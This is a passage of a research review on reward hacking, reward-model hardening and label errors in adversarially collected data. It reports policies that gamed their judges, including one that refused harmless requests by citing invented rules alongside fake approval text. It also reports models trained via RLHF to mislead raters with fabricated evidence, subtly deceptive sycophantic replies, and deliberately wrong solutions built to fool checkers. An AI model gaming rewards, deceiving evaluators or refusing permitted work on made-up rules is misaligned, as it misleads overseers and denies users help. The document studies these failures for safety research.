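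Some of the smaller judges predicted a score directly. Policies trained with these judges showed familiar reward hacking, with their scores from the training judge becoming nearly perfect while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Using a larger training judge delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

Other judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, which they learned to do by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Policies trained with these judges got high scores from them and from the gold-standard judge, so they succeeded by the experiment's own standard of truth. The gold-standard judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply.

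The researchers then read about 100 outputs from one of these policies. It had learned to refuse harmless requests. In each case it cited a made-up rule against the request and added text that looked like a separate assessment approving the refusal. For example, it refused when a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. Most human raters could reject such a response within a minute.

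The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compared the responses, this policy won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranked the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. It won only 39 percent on the benchmark's harder general prompts, but another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs, won 86 percent on them. The gold-standard judge's instructions already included warnings about manipulation, and the judge still missed the trick after the researchers rewrote the warnings to target it directly.

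Testing how well the judges agreed with the gold scores would not have predicted these results. A judge that learned to reason without seeing the gold-standard judge's reasoning scored 85.1 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, while its counterpart that had seen the reasoning scored 85.9. Yet policies trained with the first judge fooled only that judge. A plausible explanation is that a judge that copies another's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the copy can exploit the original as well.

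This result is awkward for adversarial training because a search for disagreement between the small reasoning judge and the gold-standard judge would tend to miss these outputs, which both scored highly. If the gold-standard judge had labeled them, it would have approved them, and they could have entered the next round of training as examples of good responses. The researchers caught the problem by reading the outputs themselves.

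Wang and colleagues see a similar danger in systems where the policy and its evaluator keep training against each other, because as the two adapt, they may settle on errors that neither corrects. One such system, APO, trains the reward model against the policy's latest outputs without new human annotation at every step. Work on another, URPO, showed that rewards a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator. Wang and colleagues conclude that such loops need either external preference data or rigorous adversarial competition.

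### Labels by construction

Researchers who label by construction need no judge, and they have found several ways to make the outputs.

In REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang's method, the policy trained on reversed preferences generates a bad response one token at a time. At each step, the method takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one with the best combination of likelihood and reward-model score. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, they run the same procedure with a well-aligned policy and search for low scores instead.

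Pathmanathan and Huang do this only for the 5 percent of training pairs they expect to be most influential, and keep the outputs that reverse the reward model's ranking. In most of their tests, the retrained reward models were more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on one dataset and from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on the other.

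Two language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, checked whether the outputs belonged to the intended class, mostly by rating how harmful they were. One published example shows how narrow such a label can be. A user asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank, and the response is a refusal full of misspellings and random capital letters. The method labels it good because it refuses. The reward model gave it −1.2, while two responses that went along with the request scored 2.1 and 3.3. It is fair to call this an error if the only question is harmlessness, but the refusal is terribly written, and a human rater asked about overall quality might hesitate.

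Tamber and colleagues use even simpler rules. They take a response that a human has already rejected, change some of its words or characters, and count a failure if it now outscores the chosen response. They also insert a random sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages into a good response and count any rise in the score as a failure, since an irrelevant sentence cannot improve an answer. They point out that this avoids defining what makes a response undesirable. But the first rule relies on the original human label, so if the rater rejected the better response, the same error affects every edited version.

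In the most extreme cases, the outputs are so bad that no one needs to check them. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write responses, then used a fixed scrambling of its vocabulary to replace every token with a different one. The reward model scored the scrambled text, and the attacker learned from the score. The attacker needed neither a second reward model nor access to the target model's internal workings.

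The main target was a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. It gave the scrambled texts an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, and all 800 scrambled texts outscored the corresponding GPT-5 answer. A second kind of scrambling, which reads one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary, succeeded 97.6 percent of the time.

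Random tokens scored −3.4 on average, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to all nonsense, and the attacker had to find particular patterns. In the second kind of scrambling, the scores of these patterns depended on length. The texts averaged about 7 when cut to 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues did not need raters because the texts their attack produced are obviously meaningless. The attack therefore has little bearing on outputs that are hard to judge. The researchers also turned off the usual penalty for drifting away from ordinary text, so their results show what the reward model would accept more than what a normal training run would produce.

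### Inserting one flaw into a good answer

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) takes a more demanding approach, pairing good answers with versions that each contain one added flaw. Its test set, RewardHackBench, includes 784 such pairs on law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted to the New York bar wrote or revised the questions and good answers, with help from model-written drafts and existing legal test sets. GPT-5-mini then added the flaws while keeping each answer's length and structure. The flawed versions were on average only 1 percent longer, so length alone could not explain many of a reward model's right or wrong choices.

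Three US law students, supervised by an attorney, reviewed every pair and could accept it, send it back for revision or reject it. Their checks included whether the good answer was correct, whether the damaged answer had only the intended flaw, and whether the damaged answer was obviously worse for some other reason. The set also includes 419 pairs from an existing general-purpose benchmark.

In one example, a tenant asks about defenses against eviction from a flat with mold and unreliable heating. The damaged answer gives much the same advice as the other answer but supports it with an invented court case and a realistic citation. A lay rater would have to look up the case to notice. The person who assembled the pair can label it without checking, because they already know the case is invented.

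Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of all test pairs. Results for particular flaws varied much more. When the damaged answer dropped cautious words such as "likely" or "generally" and presented its conclusions as certain, one reward model preferred the good answer only 21 percent of the time. When the damaged answer left out one element of a legal test, none of the eight got more than 79 percent right.

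The review was not designed to measure how often these flaws fool people. The students saw the good answer next to the damaged one and were told which flaw the damaged one was supposed to have. Confirming a known flaw is much easier than finding an unknown one in a single response.

The labels are also not purely factual. Citing an invented case is an error by any standard, but one category consists of answers that reach the same legal conclusion in heavier jargon. The way these answers were constructed guarantees that the wording changed, but calling them worse requires a judgment about good legal writing.

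Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) measured how often mistakes occur in constructing pairs of good and flawed responses for *PERSEVALBENCH*, a benchmark that tests whether AI evaluators can tell when an assistant has used information about a user properly. In one scenario, a user who wanted an online course later decides a hybrid one would be better. The good response follows the new preference, and the flawed one follows the old. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios and both responses, with up to three attempts at any response that failed an automatic check.

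Two people then examined the flawed responses in 100 of the 403 scenarios. They confirmed the intended error in 88, and the researchers revised the other 12. If the same rate holds for the other 303 scenarios, about 36 of their flawed responses lack the intended error. Some of these may be bad in a different way, in which case the label "bad" is still right but the description of the flaw is wrong.

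Two other people, who had not seen the benchmark's answers, decided how much each piece of user information ought to affect the response. After they settled their differences, 86.3 percent of their decisions matched the benchmark, so there was some disagreement even about the rules that define an error. The same two people also judged individual responses, based only on the conversation. These responses had not been selected for their ability to fool a reward model, and the two agreed with each other 83.5 percent of the time.

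People were nonetheless far better than the AI evaluators at recognizing when a response ignored a preference it should have followed. Human annotators recognized this error in 94.4 percent of cases, and the best reported AI evaluator in 63.9 percent. The AI evaluators often detected an error but labeled it as the opposite one, saying that the response had used information it should have left out. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, so an AI adjudicator would apparently have struggled with these cases even when shown the evidence.

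### What constructed labels leave out

Constructed labels take little work to produce, since a developer can make thousands of them without asking anyone to detect a flaw. For a flaw like an invented court case, they are also about as certain as labels get. They avoid the problem with the over-optimized policy, where nobody could tell whether the outputs were good or the raters had missed something. Whoever inserts a flaw knows it is there, so showing the outputs to raters directly measures how often they miss it.

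A benchmark designer can insert only flaws that someone has already thought of, while a policy in training can settle on whatever raises its score, including a kind of error that no one has named. For example, outputs in the Meta and Yale study contained made-up rules, such as a fake policy that forbids essays. Before anyone had read those outputs, a designer would have had little reason to insert that flaw.

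The evidence is mixed on whether training a reward model on a few known flaws protects it against others. Liu, Bo and colleagues, who built RewardHackBench, also repaired the eight reward models by using a small set of constructed pairs to edit the final layer, which produces the score. The repair raised the share of correct preferences by an average of 21 percentage points on the kinds of flaw it targeted. On the other kinds in the same benchmark, results changed by less than five points in either direction, and three of the eight models got slightly worse. However, one model improved by 21 points on a separate benchmark, so some of the benefit can carry over.

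Tamber and colleagues likewise found that training against one type of edit often failed to protect against another, though combining several types worked better. But the researchers had chosen all of those types in advance.

Constructing examples can therefore miss errors that all reward models share, just as Adv-RM does. For instance, once someone has noticed that policies invent statistics to support a wrong answer, developers can insert invented statistics into as many good answers as they like. But someone first has to read an output that every reward model scored highly and realize that it is wrong.

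## Second checks of examples collected because a model failed on them

For years, researchers have collected examples that fool language models, usually from people who write a question, supply the answer and keep the question if the model gets it wrong. In several projects, other people then checked the answers, which showed how often the question's writer was wrong when the writer and the model disagreed.

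### Why disagreements collect labeling errors

Suppose people label 1,000 statements as true or false and get 5 percent wrong, while a model gets 10 percent wrong. If the errors are independent, the people and the model give the same wrong label to 5 statements. Only the people are wrong on another 45, and only the model is wrong on another 95. They therefore disagree on 140 statements, and the people are wrong on 45 of these, or 32 percent.

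A researcher who keeps only the disagreements starts with labels that are 95 percent right and ends with labels that are 68 percent right. Most correct labels drop out because the model agrees with them, while nearly all the wrong ones stay. If $h$ is the human error rate and $m$ the model's, the share of disagreements that are the human's fault is

$$\frac{h(1-m)}{h(1-m) + m(1-h)}$$

The share rises as the model improves, even if people label as carefully as before. The human error rate is 5 percent throughout the table.

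| Model error rate | Disagreements per 1,000 | Share that are the human's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 230 | 17% |
| 10% | 140 | 32% |
| 5% | 95 | 50% |
| 2% | 68 | 72% |

A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose a second person labels the 140 disagreements without seeing the earlier answers, and also gets 5 percent wrong. They would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct labels and only 2 of the 45 wrong ones, so about 2 percent of the confirmed labels would be wrong. If they tended to make the same mistakes and confirmed 20 of the 45 wrong labels, 18 percent of the confirmed labels would be wrong.

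The hardening loop selects examples in the same way. A suspect enters the training data as a bad example only if the adjudicator rejects it despite the reward model's high score, so the labeling errors among these examples are good responses that the adjudicator wrongly rejected.

### Writers who tried to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented early case, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. Crowdworkers received a passage and a target label, and were asked to write a statement that fit the label but that a model would get wrong. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and up to ten in later rounds.

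Two people other than the writer labeled each example that appeared to fool the model, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. Writers earned a bonus when others confirmed that they had fooled the model. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process.

They published the model's error rate before and after this check, so we can work out how many claimed successes failed it. The table gives numbers per 1,000 statements.

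| Round | Claimed successes | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Share not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 297 | 183 | 114 | 38% |
| 2 | 166 | 81 | 85 | 51% |
| 3 | 175 | 86 | 89 | 51% |
| All | 185 | 95 | 90 | 49% |

Other people confirmed only about half of the writers' claims that the model was wrong. Not all of the unconfirmed claims were mistakes by the writers, since some statements were ambiguous and verifiers make mistakes too.

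Between the first two rounds, confirmed successes fell by more than half, but unconfirmed ones fell by only a quarter. The formula predicts roughly this pattern for a better model. The extra attempts may also have contributed, because a writer who has failed six times might start submitting doubtful statements.

A linguist examined 500 of the statements that passed the second check in each round and flagged only 3 to 4 percent as ambiguous or debatable. Verified examples were much more useful for training than the same number of unverified ones. In the later rounds, models trained on the unverified examples did no better than chance.

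Verifiers could still confirm a label that a specialist might dispute. In one passage, a man named Greg answers a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The writer wrote a statement that he gave "some" of it and labeled the statement "definitely incorrect", and both verifiers agreed. The model had answered "definitely correct". In everyday English "some" suggests "not all", but in logic anyone who gives all of something has also given some of it, so the model's answer is defensible.

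*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public platform and extended it to question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Validated model errors made up 33 to 44 percent of all examples, depending on the task. Kiela and colleagues did not publish the error rates before validation, so we can't calculate how many claimed errors failed validation. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and verify, compared with about $0.50 for an example in an earlier dataset collected without a model. They expected the cost to increase as models became harder to fool.

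Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to using such collections as tests. If a test contains only one model's mistakes, a new model can do well on it by making different mistakes rather than fewer. The Adversarial NLI results fit this objection. When trained on the same data, RoBERTa beat the older model BERT by about five points on an ordinary test, but by less than one point on the rounds that writers had collected against RoBERTa. For the same reason, if a retrained reward model does well on its predecessor's failures, that is weak evidence that it has fewer failures overall, and developers need to run a fresh search.

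### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, and its collection process made labeling errors likely. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors submitted each question with an answer, and the question went forward only if leading models failed it. Every model tested had to fail an exact-answer question, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors could win up to $5,000 for a question, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

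Models nearly always fail a question whose answer key is wrong. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000, which went to human reviewers. If 5 percent of all attempts had a wrong key and the models failed nearly all of these, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27 percent. Keeping only the questions that models fail can therefore turn a modest error rate into a large one, though the 5 percent is an assumption and some attempts may have been revisions of the same question.

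The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions would presumably take an expert much longer.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its agent Crow together with independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. The other 20 percent depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

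One question asked what the rarest noble gas on Earth was in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that papers on terrestrial noble gases don't count it. The models were marked wrong on this question, but a model that named a naturally occurring gas arguably gave a better answer than the official one.

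The organizers replied in a revision of their paper. Before the release, they had asked experts to audit 300 questions, used the results to remove or fix similar problems elsewhere, and then audited another 300. Question writers could answer objections. In the end, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the public answers. In a new check of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18 percent.

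The same check would have counted 25 percent of the questions as faulty if one dissenting expert had been enough. Phan and colleagues consider that rule too harsh because in several cases one reviewer knew of something, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed an answer the others doubted. This is a fair point, and it probably explains some of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's. But their procedure may be too lenient, since the question writers who defended their questions had an interest in keeping them.

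Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts made the decision after seeing both kinds of evidence. If a question was faulty but looked fixable, two expert teams independently proposed repairs, and the internal experts chose or combined them.

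They accepted 668 questions (27 percent) without changes, repaired 1,143 (46 percent), and could not settle the remaining 689 (28 percent). Some repairs changed only the explanation or the notation, so the 73 percent of questions that were not accepted unchanged did not all have wrong official answers. When an answer had a fault, it was usually incorrect rather than vague or badly formatted.

One repaired question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences. The corrected answer is exactly 1, as the theory implies. An engineer might still defend the original answer, so whether the correction is right depends on what the question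 was meant to test.

After the repairs, GPT-5.2's accuracy on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed rose from 14 to 52 percent, and six other models gained between 30 and 40 points. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from faulty questions and answer keys.

All seven models also scored higher on these repaired questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole, where GPT-5.2 scored 43 percent. So the repaired questions don't seem to have been unusually hard, and many probably got into the benchmark because their answer keys were wrong. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the released benchmark also includes questions that the experts could not settle.

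These gains may overstate how many of the original answers were wrong. The internal experts saw the models' attempts before deciding, and Zhai and colleagues treated strong disagreement with the models as a sign that an answer might be wrong. If the models shared a mistake and the experts accepted it, the change would raise the models' scores without making the answer right. The experts made the final decision, which limits this risk but does not remove it.

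### Ordinary datasets

The same selection happens when researchers review a model's apparent errors on any labeled dataset. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models could tell if a text argues for or against a claim, using samples of 200 from two well-known collections, UKP and Args.me. They found flaws in the collections, such as off-topic entries and premises that merely restate the conclusion, even though seven crowdworkers had independently labeled each sentence in UKP.

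An earlier system had matched 68.5 percent of the UKP labels and 89.5 percent of the Args.me labels. At those rates, a sample of 200 from each dataset would contain 63 apparent errors on UKP and 21 on Args.me. If 10 labels in each sample were wrong and the system was right about all 10, wrong labels would account for 16 percent of the apparent errors on UKP and 48 percent on Args.me. Treating every disagreement as a model error would therefore misclassify a much larger share of the disagreements on Args.me, where the system did better.

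Dataset papers often don't tell readers how many errors remain after a quality check. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) reviewed the checklists that major AI conferences use for new datasets and found that these are mostly filled in with answers such as "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The researchers proposed scoring datasets on ten aspects of quality instead, tried this by hand on 100 papers, and checked the quality of their own annotations. For adversarial data, the most useful number would be the share of labels that a second, independent check overturned, as in the Adversarial NLI results.

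### What carries over to reward models

As hardening succeeds, fewer bad outputs remain, so a growing share of the new "bad" labels will be wrong. Suppose adjudicators reject 35 percent of bad outputs and 20 percent of good ones, the rates assumed earlier for timed raters. If only 100 of 1,000 suspected outputs are bad, they reject 35 bad outputs and 180 good ones, so 16 percent of the rejections are correct. An independent second opinion on each rejection is therefore most useful in the late rounds, when developers may be tempted to skip it because the search finds so few bad outputs.

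But checking rejections cannot reveal the bad outputs that adjudicators approved. Adversarial NLI had the same gap, since statements on which the model agreed with the writer went into the training data without verification. Humanity's Last Exam discarded questions when the models' answers matched the answer key, so nobody knows how often the matching answers were wrong. In the example of true and false statements, suppose that people and the model were both wrong about 25 statements instead of 5. The share of disagreements in which the human was wrong would fall from 32 to 25 percent, and the labels would look more accurate only because checking disagreements would miss more of the errors. To find such errors, developers would also have to recheck a sample of the approved outputs, with better evidence than the first rater had.

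Verification by other people can also discard the most valuable examples. Dynabench was designed to collect examples that a model would get wrong but another person would get right. That rule is sensible for a language test, where an example that confuses everyone is probably a bad one. In reward-model hardening, however, developers especially want to find bad outputs that fool both the reward model and most people. If one careful adjudicator notices an invented quotation and two hurried verifiers do not, a majority vote will remove the correct label.

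The biggest difference is that most of these datasets have answers someone can check. An expert can look up a chemical fact or reread a passage, but there may be no fact that settles whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one. Nie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to apply their method to generated text. Kiela and colleagues pointed out that such tasks lack a ground truth and suggested, among other things, asking annotators whether a generated text was good enough, but this relies on the human judgment the check was supposed to test.

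Humanity's Last Exam gives some idea of how hard this could be. Its rules banned open-ended and subjective questions, but experts still disagreed with about one answer in six. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, the natural sciences and computer science. Of the engineering and humanities questions they had not accepted as published, they marked roughly three quarters of the answers as uncertain. Preference judgments include many questions that the benchmark would not have allowed.

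Bowman and Dahl distinguish between rater disagreements caused by careless mistakes, by unclear instructions and by legitimate differences in interpretation. Extra labels can correct careless mistakes, and a pilot study can reveal unclear instructions. For legitimate differences, they suggest either dropping the example or recording how the labels were divided.

A reward model can learn from a divided vote. If 60 percent of raters prefer one response to another, training on all their votes pushes the difference between the scores toward $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, a slight preference. If developers keep only the majority verdict, the same loss keeps pushing the scores apart, as though everyone had agreed. Recording the split avoids false certainty about matters of taste, but it is wrong when 60 percent of the raters missed a factual error in the response they preferred. Someone still has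 to determine whether the raters disagreed because of taste or because some of them missed an error.

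## Experiments on people rating outputs trained to win approval

Wen and colleagues had people judge a language model's outputs from before and after RLHF, using two tasks with reliable gold labels so that they could count the raters' mistakes. This is probably the most direct measurement of how people handle outputs that training has made more convincing, although critics have since found serious problems with the model training.

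### Raters, time limits and pay

One task was reading comprehension. Each question concerned a long passage and had two possible answers: the right one and the wrong one that had tempted the most people. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the right answer. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. A rater then had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was correct.

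In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program for an algorithmic problem, and a rater had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Raters could write their own tests and run the program on them. The gold label came from the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues first hired 45 readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) through the freelancing site Upwork, and 20 programmers (mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering). After a trial of ten items each, they dropped people who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or submitted work that looked like ChatGPT's, which left 35 readers and 10 programmers. Unscreened raters might well have done worse.

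Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers' pay also depended on their stated confidence. They earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $1 for a wrong verdict at full confidence, and $2 for answering "unsure". A programmer could always maximize expected pay by claiming full confidence in the likelier verdict, so Wen and colleagues warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability.

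They sampled 250 questions for each task. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output. An output counted as approved if the rater was more than 50 percent confident that it was correct, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on earlier human judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

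The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. True correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. By design, then, the reward didn't penalize the errors that raters were also likely to miss, which were those that simple tests don't catch.

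### Error rates before and after training

RLHF raised approval in all three cases but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

| Task and training reward | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | Rise in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 |
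| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 |

A coin toss has an error rate of 50 percent, so in the first case readers would have done better by guessing.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions. About 100 of the 250 questions qualified, which gives each rate a sampling error of roughly five percentage points. Increases of 18 to 24 points are too large to be due to chance.

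After the model's training, readers also approved more wrong answers with 100 percent confidence. Programmers approved more wrong programs too, but the increase was mostly at 75 percent confidence, even though claiming full confidence paid better. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

The extra errors don't seem to come from laziness. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible raters can't explain the result either, because the error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of raters, depending on the case. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters (p = 0.049).

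In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true answers and had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, taught the models to mislead. On the reading task, however, training on true answers did not improve the arguments. This left many readers unsure, and "unsure" counted as a rejection, which may partly explain why false positives rose less on that task.

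### What misled the raters

Raters gave written reasons for their verdicts, and Wen and colleagues used these to work out why the trained models were more convincing.

On the reading task, the model invented evidence before and after training. Before training, raters often noticed that this evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, but after training it supported the answer. The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to favor the wrong answer, and these could mislead even a rater who checked them. Its arguments were also more consistent. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted raters that something was wrong.

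The trained model's programs misled raters partly because they contained fewer of the familiar mistakes that raters often looked for first, such as code that reads past the end of a list. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some from the trained model passed all of the rater's tests. One rater wrote four tests, saw the program pass them all and declared full confidence in it, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests.

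### Whether ordinary training produces such outputs

Wen and colleagues distinguish their work from experiments in which researchers deliberately train or instruct a model to deceive. They write that the misleading behavior in their study "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices".

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025). On the reading task, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86 to 89 percent as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument it was scoring, without the story.

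The policy therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize it. Almost the only way to raise the score was to produce a more persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained policies chose the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98 percent of their answers. The raters were therefore judging arguments for answers chosen almost without regard to the story.

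Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both it and the policy the full story. They replaced the original policy, Llama 2, with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not process that much text. They also had the policy reason before answering. True accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the original experiment.

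In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the score rises, and this no longer happened, though accuracy stayed near chance. This suggests that the older model or the prompts contributed to the original reward hacking, which they attribute entirely to the missing text. Their definition is also narrow for this purpose, because a policy whose accuracy stays flat may still be learning to write more convincing arguments.

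The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training, or the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model.

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique on LessWrong, an online forum. They said that flawed reward models were part of the design, since the study was a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a failure so that researchers can study it. They had not prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They pointed out that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on the full texts. They said they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people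 who have no time to check a long source, and that judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply's argument that the reward model resembled a hurried rater is reasonable. Its justification for training a policy that can rarely see the evidence for the right answer is weaker. Readers of the original paper would not have known about either choice. The reading experiments are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is plausible but think these experiments greatly exaggerate it.

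The critique mostly does not affect the human results, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the rating study and found no problem implying that Wen and colleagues miscounted the raters' errors. People who had the whole passage approved most of the wrong answers. This finding matters more for adjudication than the dispute about training does, because an adversarial search returns high-scoring bad outputs regardless of how they arose.

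Still, the measured rates may not apply to other outputs. A policy that cannot see a story has to invent its quotations, which a simple program could catch by searching the story. A policy that could see the story might make subtler errors. Wen and colleagues also sampled the policy's outputs at random. A search would keep only the highest-scoring outputs, and under the selection model those fool people more often.

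### Choosing between a correction and a convincing falsehood

An older experiment came closer to an adversarial search. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and studied replies to a user who states one and asks for a comment. For each misconception, a model wrote a truthful reply explaining why the user was wrong. It also wrote 4,096 replies under instructions to deceive people subtly, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

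The researchers tested these replies on the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored the deceptive reply above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95 percent of misconceptions. It usually scored a full explanation above the deceptive reply, but for the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, it scored the deceptive reply higher 45 percent of the time.

Five crowdworkers then compared each deceptive reply with the full explanation, without looking anything up. They mostly preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues had measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. People therefore tended to do worse on misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true, as would be expected if people and the model shared the same errors.

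Some of this decline may come from the gold labels. The hardest group includes "all cells have nucleus", which is plainly false, but also "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic", whose truth depends on what counts as an epidemic. A crowdworker who preferred a reply defending the second statement was not clearly wrong. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the statements may be true, and they call the dataset a proof of concept.

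These crowdworkers had an advantage over the readers in the later study because they saw the truth next to the falsehood. But they could not check any facts, while the readers had the source text.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for this preference in 15,000 ordinary comparisons from a public dataset. A match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response a rater chose, but the effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited the question with three datasets and considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the biggest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. In ordinary preference data, raters thus seem to favor unwarranted agreement only in some cases.

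### Fooling people with and without training

If the questions are hard enough, people may approve of an AI's wrong answers even when it wasn't trained to win approval. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment using questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Other people saw an AI's answer without any explanation or sources. They agreed with 78.2 percent of the wrong answers and 67.2 percent of the right ones, and they spent an average of 0.89 minutes on the wrong ones, compared with 1.05 for the right ones.

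The researchers attribute this to their choice of questions and don't expect it to hold generally, but an adversarial search selects cases in a similar way. Selecting cases that misled one group of people was enough to make another group trust wrong answers more than right ones, and people didn't look at those wrong answers for any longer.

Training a model to fool another model can also make it better at fooling people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to recognize correct solutions to grade-school math problems. They also trained a larger model to play two roles, one rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the small model and the other for wrong solutions that convinced it. As training went on, people with limited time became worse at judging the wrong solutions and better at judging the correct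 ones.

The wrong solutions were intentional, so this experiment doesn't show what ordinary training would produce. It does show that people can also miss errors that a learned checker misses, which is the main worry about adversarial outputs. The checker, a small model, learned from true answers rather than human ratings, so it cannot have picked up this weakness from raters. Some wrong solutions may be hard for any limited checker to catch.

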